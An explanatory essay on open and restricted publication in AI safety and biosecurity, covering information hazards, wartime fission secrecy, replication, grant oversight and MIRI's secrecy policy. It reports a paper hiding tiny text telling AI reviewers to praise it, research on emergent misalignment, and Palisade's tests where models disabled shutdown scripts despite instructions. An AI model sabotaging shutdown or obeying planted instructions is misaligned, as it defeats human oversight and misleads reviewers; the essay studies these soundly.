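# Open and restricted publication in AI safety and biosecurity research

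## What does it mean for safety research to be open or restricted?

Safety research aims to lower the chance of a catastrophe, such as a deliberate pandemic, an AI system that helps people carry out attacks, or a collapse of the cryptography that banks rely on. People who do this work usually have to study the danger closely. An AI company that wants to know whether its chatbot would help a poisoner has to find out how much it helps, and a virologist who studies which viruses could spread among humans may learn how to make one spread. Scientists publish so that others can check and reuse their findings, and funders rely on that checking, but a few readers may want to use the findings to cause the harm the research was meant to prevent.

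Dual-use research has a good purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. The term covers a lot of ordinary science and doesn't specify how likely or severe the harm is.

Research is legible when outsiders can inspect and judge its aims, methods and results. It is opaque when someone withholds some or all of it from them, whatever the reason. A company guarding a product and a virologist guarding a protocol both do opaque research, and they can look much the same from outside. Published research is not always legible, because a team can post many undocumented files that nobody else can understand.

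The word "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott. His book *Seeing Like a State* describes how governments imposed surnames, standard measures and property registers so that officials could understand places they did not know. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) also describes the harm this can do. In his example, German foresters replanted mixed woods as rows of a single species, which were easier to count, and the forests later sickened.

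### How true information can do harm

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), which sorts these risks into about thirty kinds. Four matter most for decisions about publishing research.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard requires only a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the details. Bostrom's example is using fission to make a bomb. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough, because others then know their effort won't be wasted.

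An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. Someone who wants to do damage has a huge number of options, most of them ineffective, and a well-meaning expert who points out the most dangerous one does part of the search for them. This weakens the argument that publishing is harmless because the information is already on the internet. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

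A signalling hazard comes from what people's actions reveal about them, regardless of what they say. In Bostrom's example, able researchers may avoid a topic that attracts cranks to protect their reputations, and the topic then goes unstudied. A laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on a subject creates the same kind of hazard, since its rivals may guess why.

Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because the benefits of information are so large. When the danger comes from having only partial information, the solution may be to release more.

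### Layers and audiences

A study's owners can publish some parts of it and withhold others, though people tend to argue about publication as if it were all or nothing. These separate parts, called disclosure layers, are the study's existence and funder, the question, the method, the data and code, the results, and any hazardous detail. Possible audiences include the general public, vetted peers, the funder and the government. Sharing withheld material with vetted people under agreed terms is called controlled access.

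In a hypothetical study, a team tests how much a chatbot helps novices with restricted biology tasks. It gives forty novices the chatbot and forty others an ordinary search engine. Twenty of the chatbot users (50 per cent) and twelve of the search engine users (30 per cent) succeed. The team publishes the success rates, shares the task questions with vetted peers, and withholds the transcripts of the novices' conversations with the chatbot.

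| Layer | In this study | Public | Vetted peers | Funder | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and funder | That the study took place, and who paid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question | Does the chatbot help more than a search engine? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Method | Group sizes, time limits, scoring rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and code | Task questions, scoring scripts | No | Yes | No | On request |
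| Results | Success rates of 50 and 30 per cent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hazardous detail | Transcripts | No | No | No | No |

A newspaper reader learns that the chatbot made a difference, but cannot tell whether the tasks resemble anything a real attacker would need to do. A vetted peer can judge how realistic the tasks are, but cannot check whether the graders scored the attempts correctly, because nobody outside the team has seen the transcripts. The funder knows no more than the newspaper reader. That may be sensible, since a foundation has little use for a file of dangerous questions and might leak it, but the funder must then rely on the peers to judge the tasks and on the team alone for the scoring.

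The published layer can also be unsafe. A would-be attacker who reads about a gain of 20 percentage points learns that the chatbot is worth trying. If the team regularly published small gains and withheld large ones, readers would soon infer that a missing number meant a large gain.

A case of layered disclosure is unfolding in cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the public that the findings do not affect the newer US standards for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. They are withholding which algorithms are weak, what methods they used, and the exact dates of discovery. The US government learned of the findings earlier, and the companies consulted it on what to disclose and when.

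Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two other attacks in some detail. One significantly weakens a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other works on a cut-down version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in production. Anthropic disclosed far more here than in the previous case, although both were in the same field. The obvious difference is that nobody yet depended on what the researchers had broken in July.

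The December findings also had effects before anyone described them properly. Earlier that week the US National Security Agency had called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies, while a separate government statement on the same day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. The joint statement was partly an attempt to calm things down, which fits Bostrom's point about partial information. But because of it, any rival laboratory now knows that there is something to find. The companies answer that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Whether that holds depends on how soon others would have made the discoveries unaided,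 which outsiders cannot judge while the methods and dates stay secret.

### Why researchers withhold things

Researchers withhold material for at least five reasons, and much of the argument about secrecy arises because people have different reasons in mind.

The concern about misuse is that a reader will use the material to hurt people. The natural remedy is to withhold only the part that would help an attacker, publish the rest, and offer vetted people controlled access. The withholding may have to be permanent, and it does little good if the attacker can get the same knowledge or capability another way.

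Security means protecting a particular system, such as software with an unrepaired flaw or a laboratory's own defences. Waiting mostly solves the problem, because the details do much less damage once the owners have repaired or replaced the system. Other engineers can then learn from the details. The December findings seem to be this kind of case. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, though the rest of the internet may take longer.

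A more ordinary reason to restrict publication is to keep tests valid. If the questions in an AI test reach the web, developers may unintentionally train on them, and later scores will partly measure memorization. Unless the questions are themselves dangerous, people can read them without causing harm, so researchers can show them to a funder or regulator, publish a few examples, and release the full set when they retire the test.

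Researchers may have a legal duty to restrict what they publish because of patients' privacy, contracts, export controls or classified information. A researcher has to obey these rules even if she thinks a particular one is silly. She can seek consent or a licence, or prepare a redacted version, but she cannot decide on her own to publish in full.

Firms also withhold methods for commercial advantage, to keep competitors from copying them. This is normal for a firm, but it has nothing to do with safety, and funders can address it by bargaining. They can make release a condition of funding, accept a delay, or fund someone else.

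Most of these reasons are old and respectable. Bostrom lists national security, trade secrets, patient anonymity and the avoidance of research bias among the cases in which people already accept ignorance. He also warns that restriction policies have "often served special interests". Several reasons can apply at once, and people tend to mention the most respectable one. In the chatbot study, the team might keep the questions private both because they are dangerous and because publication would spoil the test. It might keep the transcripts private because they contain hazardous answers, or because they would embarrass the company that made the chatbot. If the team cites only "security", a funder does not know which remedy to ask for.

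### The physicists who tried to keep fission quiet

Physicists attempted a layered scheme of this kind in 1939. News had just spread that the uranium nucleus could split, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that a chain of these splits might make a bomb. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructs what followed in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). At the end of March, Szilard's circle cabled a proposal to the leading French group. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them, and manuscripts would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Enrico Fermi, whose first response to Szilard had been "Nuts!", reluctantly went along. Two prominent British physicists, a rival group in Washington, and Niels Bohr, who doubted that the scheme would work, did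 too.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact. It had already published the news that fission releases neutrons, the particles that could keep a chain reaction going. Its members disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing credit, and with it the money for work on nuclear power. A mistaken news story had also persuaded them that the Americans were already releasing results. The official US history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a letter sent to an American journal before all the Americans had joined. After Joliot refused, Fermi and Szilard released their own papers, and on 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed. Szilard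 had been trying to withhold data; the idea of a fission bomb had never been secret. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) write that it was "common knowledge" that such a bomb had come closer.

The second attempt, in the summer of 1940 as France was falling, worked better. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them, and within weeks the committee controlled which ones appeared. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Szilard had also asked for a fund to compensate young physicists, for whom not publishing was a sacrifice. Weart suggests that secrecy may have altered the war, because Fermi withheld a measurement showing that carbon would suit a reactor, while German physicists wrongly gave up on carbon. But Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths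 of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, find that German graphite was too impure, that Germany lacked the raw material to make better graphite, and that a German physicist had identified the impurity by 1941 anyway. If they are right, Fermi's measurement would have helped Germany very little. Secrecy is more likely to have mattered for a paper by Louis Turner, also withheld in 1940, which predicted the element now called plutonium and its use as a nuclear fuel.

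Outsiders could see that American physicists were publishing less, however. TIME told its wartime readers that American science had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the main physics journal had shrunk from two issues a month to one. A foreign physicist who followed the journals could have guessed why. The Soviet government didn't need to guess, because its intelligence services had learned of the British and American projects soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*.

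## What does public scrutiny do for the reliability of findings?

In 1940, American physicists withheld their fission papers to keep them from Germany, which also kept them from nearly everyone who might have spotted a mistake. The work happened to be good, but a funder or regulator who has to rely on secret work today would want better assurance than luck. The usual way to get it is to let outsiders look for errors. How much that helps depends on what the outsiders are allowed to see and whether they look.

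### What strangers do with a study

An outsider first has to learn that the study took place, which requires disclosing only the existence layer. If a team runs five studies and announces only the one that worked, readers will trust that result too much unless they know about the other four.

An outsider can use the question, method and results to check whether the numbers are consistent and whether the conclusion follows. In the hypothetical chatbot study, with 40 novices in each group, a gap at least as wide as 20 successes to 12 would occur about 7 per cent of the time even if the chatbot made no difference. That is above the usual 5 per cent cut-off, so the evidence for the main finding is weaker than it looks. A reader can work this out without seeing the transcripts.

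Close reading can also catch hidden text and inaccurate charts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that Nick Brown, who hunts for misconduct in papers, found a line of tiny text in a figure, coloured to match the graph, instructing any AI system reading the paper to review it favourably. A biomechanics journal had already published the paper, and its publisher then retracted it. Retraction Watch also followed a survey of 1,923 adults about generative AI and confidence at work, which a psychology journal published in April 2026. Sandra Grinschgl of the University of Bern noticed that the bars in one chart did not match their labelled values. She and two colleagues pursued the problems, but the author refused to give the editors the data needed to settle the doubts, and the journal retracted the paper.

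Rerunning an analysis takes data and code. A rerun catches bugs and shows whether the result holds under other reasonable analytical choices, but it can't catch bad data. If the graders in the chatbot study had wrongly passed four of the chatbot users, the true gap would be 10 percentage points instead of 20, and readers could find the error only by checking the transcripts.

Repeating a study with new participants is the best protection against a fluke. It requires a method that someone else can follow, the test questions, and access to the same AI system, which its developer may have retired by then.

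Finally, a public version of a report gives the team a place to publish corrections. If only six vetted people have read the report, they can tell the team about a mistake, but the people who relied on its conclusion may never hear of it.

### Merton's norms and Kantrowitz's warning

In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton described the ideals behind public scrutiny in science. One is communal sharing, which means that a finding belongs to the scientific community and its discoverer should report it to the others. Another is organised scepticism, which means that the community examines every claim by common standards before accepting it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a field has to turn these ideals into concrete rules, such as a rule that findings must be independently replicated.

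Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, argued in his essay "The Weapon of Openness" (1989) that secrecy protects bad work. Inside a secret programme, the people who control access also control who can criticise them, so a poor decision can survive for years and those who made it can keep their influence. He thought this damage built up over time, and that the Manhattan Project did well because it was short and urgent and its scientists had learned their habits in open research.

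Kantrowitz offered little systematic evidence, and some secret work has been excellent. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that IBM cryptographers had known about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, by 1974. They kept it secret after talking to the US National Security Agency, which also knew of it. Academics published the technique only around 1990, about 16 years after these cryptographers had it without the benefit of public criticism.

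If the harm from secrecy stays constant over time, an institution can reasonably accept it for decades to keep something dangerous from people who would misuse it, but if the harm grows, every restriction needs an end date. The history of secret agencies doesn't show which is true, partly because they can hide their failures and advertise their successes.

### How much one check is worth

The value of a check is easier to calculate, at least in a simplified case. A standard calculation, which John Ioannidis made famous in a 2005 paper on why so many published findings are false, uses three numbers. The prior is the share of tested ideas that are true. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. The false-positive rate is the chance that a study reports an effect when none exists.

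Share of positive results that are true = (prior × power) ÷ (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 200 are true (a prior of 0.2). With statistical power of 0.8, they detect 160 of the true ones. With a false-positive rate of 0.05, they also get positive results for 40 of the 800 false ones. Of the 200 positive results, 160 are true, so a reader should give each one a 0.80 probability of being true.

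If researchers choose how to analyse their data after seeing it, they can try several analyses and report whichever gives a positive result. With four or five independent analyses, the false-positive rate is around 0.20. False positives then rise from 40 to 160, and a positive result is as likely to be false as true.

| Situation | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
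| Strict analysis | 160 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Flexible analysis | 160 | 160 | 0.50 |
| Flexible analysis, then one successful independent replication | 128 | 8 | 0.94 |
| Flexible analysis, then a successful repeat that shares a flaw | 128 | 84 | 0.60 |

A single strict replication, with power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, would pass 128 of the 160 true claims and 8 of the 160 false ones. The probability that a claim is true therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.94 if it passes. If it fails, the probability drops to about 0.17, because 32 true claims also fail.

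The last row of the table shows what happens when the second team's check is not fully independent. Suppose a flaw in the test questions produced half of the false claims, and the second team uses the same questions. Those 80 claims pass again every time, the other 80 pass at the usual rate of 5 per cent, and the probability reaches only 0.60. Something similar happens when a company checks its own results with its own tools.

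Publication can improve these figures only indirectly, in two ways. Researchers who expect strangers to open their files may analyse the data more strictly, which moves a claim towards 0.80 before anyone has checked it. Publication also makes the replication possible. If researchers know that nobody will ever open the files, publishing a result does not make it more reliable.

### How often anyone checks

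The best available count in AI safety is small. Navaie coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Four were about training on human preferences, three about testing models for unsafe behaviour, two about explaining models' inner workings, and one about robustness to attack. Navaie checked whether each paper cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. None did, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 27.8 per cent for the share of papers that cite such a check.

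Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. This is plausible, but ten papers and one coder are weak evidence, and the interval accounts only for chance, not for coding mistakes. Timing is a bigger problem, because a paper can only cite checks that exist when it appears, and most replications come later. The pilot therefore measures how often authors arrange a check before publishing, and provides little information about how often somebody else does one afterwards. Navaie has registered a study of at least thirty papers with two coders, which would fix the first weakness but not the timing problem if it kept the same marker.

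Navaie also scored eight influential papers against eight principles of good practice, giving 0 for absent, 1 for partial and 2 for fully present. A second coder scored three of the papers and agreed on 83 per cent of the scores. For independent verification, the average was zero for the two papers on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), 0.75 for the four on human preferences and 1 for each of the other two. "Partial" is therefore a fairer summary than Navaie's, which puts verification "near zero" in every group of papers. The rubric is also more lenient than the pilot, since a paper can earn credit for a release package that others have used to check the work.

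### Two AI safety results that outsiders changed

Researchers do sometimes check findings after publication. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They released their training data. By June another team, led by Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, had produced the effect with different material, such as bad medical advice, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Earlier open models with the problem had given coherent answers only 67 per cent of the time, so the training might simply have broken them. The new models gave coherent answers 99 per cent of the time. This work strengthened and broadened the finding, but Betley's paper would still have scored zero for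 such checks in Navaie's pilot, because none existed when it was published.

Outside researchers also narrowed a claim about AI models resisting shutdown. In July 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, described an experiment in which AI models worked through simple maths problems until a message warned that the computer was about to shut down. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reused Palisade's test environment but added an instruction that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. With that instruction, the three models they tested, including o3, no longer disabled the script. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction took priority.

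In September, Palisade repeated the test with more models and more versions of the instructions. Some of the models still sabotaged the shutdown after explicit orders not to, in one condition 97 per cent of the time. The two sides still disagree about the causes, but they are now arguing about the same experiment and can say which wording produces which behaviour. Google sells one of the models, so its employees had some reason to prefer the innocent explanation. If the test had been private, readers would have had to weigh one organisation's word against another's.

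Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked on the follow-up to emergent misalignment. That is to their credit, but it is slightly worrying that much of the field's checking seems to depend on a few people with the time, skill and computing power to do it.

### The 722 manuscripts

Findings should be easiest to check in mathematics, since a proof contains everything a reader needs to verify it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder, OpenAI researchers soon backed away from the claim after outside criticism. The model had found solutions that were already in the literature. Critics could establish this quickly because the list of problems was public and they needed no information from inside the company.

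On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, describing progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others.

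OpenAI's announcement, as relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), does not identify who found the sign error. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, which is consistent with either an outsider reporting the error or an employee finding it while rechecking the work. The case is therefore good evidence that public correction can be fast and specific, but weaker evidence that outsiders are the ones who find the errors.

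We can't infer much about the overall error rate from it, either. Seventeen manuscripts, or 2.4 per cent of the total, were withdrawn or revised, but that counts only problems that surfaced within days. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected more. At a week per manuscript, one referee would need almost fourteen years to read them all, so a release of this size leaves other people with an enormous amount of checking. According to 金融界, an association of mathematicians that campaigns against AI's encroachment on the subject called the release a display of power and pointed out that mathematicians had not asked for the work.

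### When the test questions stay private

Tests of whether an AI model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon are harder to open to public scrutiny than a proof. Companies summarise them in the reports that accompany new models, often in a few lines. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists what such a summary should contain so that a reader can judge it.

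A company following STREAM explains which capability the test measures, how that capability relates to a real threat, and what score would cause concern. It gives the number and format of the questions and describes how people wrote and graded them, with a sample question where possible. It names the model version, says whether the safety filters were on, and describes how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. It reports the spread of the results as well as the average, and compares them with human performance. Then it explains how the scores led to its conclusion about risk.

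The item about effort matters because many safety claims are claims that something is absent, and a weak test can easily seem to support them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A test that catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones gives 800 models a clean result, of which 40 (5 per cent) are dangerous. If low-effort prompting means that the test catches only 40 per cent of the dangerous models, 880 models get a clean result, of which 120 (nearly 14 per cent) are dangerous. In either case, a company whose model got a clean result would report that it had passed.

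A reader with a full STREAM report still can't check the questions. There may be good reasons to keep them private, but the reader must then trust that they resemble what an attacker would need to know, that they were not in the model's training data, and that the answer key is right. If a tenth of the "correct" answers are wrong, a model that knows everything will score about 90 per cent and won't reach a company's warning threshold of 95. One sample question won't reveal these errors, but a vetted outsider who answers the whole set independently might find them. Navaie has roughly this in mind in allowing sensitive material to go to selected replicators instead of the public.

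### Does openness deliver?

Plenty of public work goes unchecked for a long time. In May 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a study claiming that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that other authors had cited the study hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it over doubts about its reliability. Anybody could have read the paper critically in the first week, but most of the people who cited it evidently didn't.

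The speed of correction also varies with who is in charge of it. Science Chronicle (2025) cites a study of retracted COVID-19 research in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints, which authors post before peer review, and 139 days for journal articles. Both kinds of paper were free to read from the day they appeared, so the difference does not measure the effect of openness. Readers could post criticism beside a preprint immediately, and it may also be easier for a preprint server to act than for a journal. The figures also exclude faulty papers that were never retracted.

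AI is making some kinds of checking much easier. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used it to audit the references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, a task no team of human readers would have taken on. Retraction Watch reports that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. AI probably also produced many of the fake references, so it is not obvious that checking is outpacing fabrication. This kind of checking is possible only where the text is public.

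There is also a theoretical argument, which the philosopher Kevin Zollman made in 2007 using a simple computer model, that communication itself can mislead a group. In the model, researchers choose between an old treatment and a new one that is slightly better. In each round, every researcher tries the treatment that looks better to her, then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. If everyone sees all the results, an unlucky run can turn the whole group against the new treatment. Nobody tries it again, so the group gets no evidence that would correct the mistake. If researchers share results only with their neighbours in a ring, unlucky results spread slowly, and somebody is usually still testing the new treatment when its results improve. Groups connected this way take longer to reach an answer but are right more often.

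Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model in 2017 across a wider range of settings. They found that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data per round, and treatments that are almost equally good. On easier problems, the well-connected group is about as reliable and reaches an answer sooner.

Parts of AI safety may well fall inside that range, since only a handful of teams study some questions, and their samples are small. Even so, the model gives little support to withholding results. It assumes that everyone reports honest data, so it leaves out the bugs and wrong answer keys that outsiders could find. The group benefits when some members keep testing the unpopular option, and Zollman showed in 2010 that researchers who start with strong and differing convictions can do that while sharing everything. Private sharing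 among a few large AI companies would resemble the fully connected group, in which misleading chance results spread fastest, and it would also keep outsiders from checking the work.

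## What does a funder need to see, and what does the demand cost?

Unlike outside readers of published research, a funder can refuse to pay until it has seen what it asked for. This matters most for restricted projects, where few outsiders are looking for mistakes. But funders often ask for "transparency" in general and then receive a lot of paperwork that lacks the information they wanted.

The funder's demand can be split into four questions: whether the team spent the money as agreed, whether it did the work, whether the work was good, and whether it was safe. A good answer to one is weak evidence about the others. A team can account for all the money and carry out the study, and the study can still be worthless or leave dangerous material where somebody might steal it.

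For the hypothetical chatbot study, the answers would come from different records and different people.

| Question | Evidence | Who can judge it | What can usually be public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the team spend the money as agreed? | Payroll, invoices, contracts with partners | An accountant | Who received how much, and for what |
| Did it do the work? | Consent forms, session logs, other records made at the time | An inspector who samples the records | That the study took place, and whether it finished |
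| Was the work good? | Method, task questions, data, scoring | People who know the field | Method and main results |
| Was it safe? | Risk assessment, access logs, accident reports | A specialist with the power to stop the work | The safety rules, and who enforces them |

An accountant doesn't need to read the task questions to confirm that the team paid eighty participants, and an inspector can check whether the novices turned up by phoning ten of them, picked at random. Judging whether the tasks were realistic requires someone competent to read the questions. The funder doesn't have to read them itself, but it needs an answer from someone other than the team.

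Safety problems also need to be reported sooner than financial ones, because a funder can recover misspent money a year later but nobody can undo the leak of a transcript. A safety report is therefore useful only if it arrives while the work is still going on and someone reads it.

### Who the funder answers to

The grantee owes these answers to the funder, which in turn owes answers to donors, taxpayers and rejected applicants. Donors and taxpayers want to know where their money went and whether the people spending it have good judgement. Rejected applicants want to know whether they lost to a better project or to a better-connected one. A programme officer who has read every page of a secret project may be well informed while all of these people learn nothing about it. A funder can also publish a complete list of its grants and have little idea what the grantees did.

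A foundation that spends one family's money doesn't have to explain its decisions as fully as a government agency does. But in a small field, those decisions can determine which lines of research exist, and rejected applicants may have no other funder to turn to. Without releasing any research, the foundation can tell applicants and the public the amount, recipient, and purpose of each grant, what kind of people judged the proposal, and whether those people had a stake in the outcome.

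### EcoHealth Alliance and the missing notebooks

The EcoHealth Alliance was a New York non-profit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people. In 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave it a grant to study coronaviruses in bats, and EcoHealth gave some of the money to partners, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Under US rules, NIH supervised EcoHealth and EcoHealth supervised its partners, so NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan laboratory.

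The Office of Inspector General (OIG) audits spending by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) covers three NIH grants to EcoHealth worth about $8.0 million. EcoHealth passed $1.8 million of this to eight partners, including $598,611 to the Wuhan Institute.

The auditors examined 150 transactions and disallowed $89,171, mostly for salaries above NIH's cap, bonuses not agreed in advance, tuition, travel and a partner's overheads. EcoHealth disputed some of this but said it had repaid the money. The sum is small compared with the $5.4 million EcoHealth had spent by then. For at least five years, EcoHealth also didn't enter its payments to partners in the public federal database, although the law required it to. This failure may matter more than the disallowed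 spending, even though it cost less. NIH already knew that the Wuhan Institute was a partner, so the missing entries mainly kept the information from taxpayers. NIH apparently didn't notice the omission until July 2020.

The safety failure involved a sensible precaution. NIH decided in 2016 that the planned experiments did not fall under a government pause on funding work that might make certain viruses more dangerous, but it still attached a condition to the grant. In the version that applied to the grant's fifth year, EcoHealth had to tell NIH immediately if an experiment produced a virus that grew more than ten times as much as the natural strain.

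EcoHealth's report on that year was due by the end of September 2019 but arrived in August 2021. NIH's rules required staff to follow up on a late report within 30 days, but the auditors found no sign that anyone had asked for this one until July 2021. When NIH staff read it, they concluded that an experiment in Wuhan appeared to have crossed the threshold for immediate notification. EcoHealth answered that it had already described the experiment in the previous year's report. The auditors agreed with NIH that a passage in an annual report is not immediate notification, but they also found that NIH had never clearly explained what the term meant. HHS OIG lists one of the audit's 15 recommendations as still open, which asks NIH to define "immediate".

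In November 2021, NIH asked for the laboratory's notebooks, which could have settled whether the two reports described one experiment or two. EcoHealth didn't have copies, so it forwarded the request to Wuhan and got no reply. EcoHealth's staff had met their Wuhan colleagues at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019, but had evidently obtained very little that they could show a third party. According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, telephoned the lead scientist in Wuhan, who assured him that the experiments were the same. NIH reasonably wanted stronger evidence than an assurance from the scientist whose work was in question.

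Sources disagree about whether EcoHealth had a right to the notebooks. The auditors write that its agreements allowed it to examine its partners' records, while HHS cites an NIH finding that the Wuhan agreement lacked the access clause that federal rules require. A right of access may not have made much difference. The Wuhan Institute had cooperated for several years but stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak, and a contract clause could not make it start again. EcoHealth would have been much better off collecting copies every year, while the institute still wanted the next payment.

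EcoHealth said it submitted the report late because NIH's computer system had locked it out. NIH's logs showed no lockout, and HHS quotes an October 2021 email in which Daszak wrote that EcoHealth had assumed it didn't need to file the report once NIH renewed the grant.

In September 2023, HHS barred the Wuhan Institute from US federal funding for ten years, after the institute failed to contest the case. HHS suspended EcoHealth in May 2024. In January 2025, HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) excluded the organisation for five years from the suspension date, until 14 May 2029.

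These findings do not establish where COVID-19 came from. The auditors did not assess the science, and NIH told them it did not believe either of the disputed experiments was associated with the pandemic virus. The lapses would have been as serious without a pandemic. NIH also acted poorly. In April 2020 it cancelled the grant "for convenience", which was not a valid ground, and did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. It had to reinstate the grant in July.

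EcoHealth could have given NIH nearly all the missing information in confidence, so the case doesn't show that it should have published more of its virology. The most important document was a routine report that nobody chased, and adding requirements wouldn't have fixed that. HHS OIG's *NIH Did Not Consistently Meet Federal Single Audit Requirements for Extramural Grants* acknowledges that the standard yearly audits of organisations that receive federal money are expensive for the government and time-consuming for grantees. Yet the title of another HHS OIG audit, *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required Audit Reports for Foreign Grant Recipients*, suggests that NIH often didn't have the reports it was supposed to be relying on. If a funder doesn't read the reports it requires, the money and time spent on them don't improve oversight.

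### A research institute stops publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that worked on the mathematical foundations of safe AI, gave its donors a harder problem when it decided to stop showing most people its new results. Nobody accused it of misusing money or hiding an accident.

The institute's director, Nate Soares, announced in November 2018 that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone made a case for releasing them. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the research only in outline. MIRI was looking for new ways to build AI systems that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train current systems. It hoped to gain "deconfusion", which Soares explained as being able to think about a subject without continually talking nonsense by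 accident.

MIRI had several reasons for the policy. It feared capability spillover, since a better understanding of how minds work might also help someone build a powerful AI sooner. It thought time was short and writing up half-formed ideas for outsiders would take too much of it. It also wanted its researchers to follow a thought without stopping to ask whether it was safe to share. Only the spillover argument depends on the research being dangerous. The others would apply to any group that finds explaining itself a distraction, so a donor might accept one reason and reject the rest. MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and raise money.

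MIRI had been cautious for some time. Before it released logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved, it had tried "paranoidly" to make sure the idea wasn't dangerous. The word comes from Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes.

Full disclosure might not have helped the average donor much. Soares expected most outsiders to see no practical interest in the work, and wrote that for the time being people would have to judge its progress mainly by abstract argument. He pointed to MIRI's record of success at this kind of research, adding "according to me, at least".

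MIRI opened its annual fundraiser four days after the announcement. MIRI (2018) reports that 345 people gave $946,981, which passed its first target of $500,000 but not its second of $1.2 million. The previous winter's appeal had raised about $2.5 million, but that was at the height of a cryptocurrency boom that had made several of MIRI's supporters rich, so the drop is poor evidence of the policy's effect on donations.

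A donor who writes under the name Larks publishes a yearly comparison of AI safety charities. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison* describes MIRI as doing mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce, and Larks had given to MIRI for years because of that work. In 2018 Larks declined to give because MIRI no longer disclosed enough to justify a donation, and because it already had a large budget and reserves.

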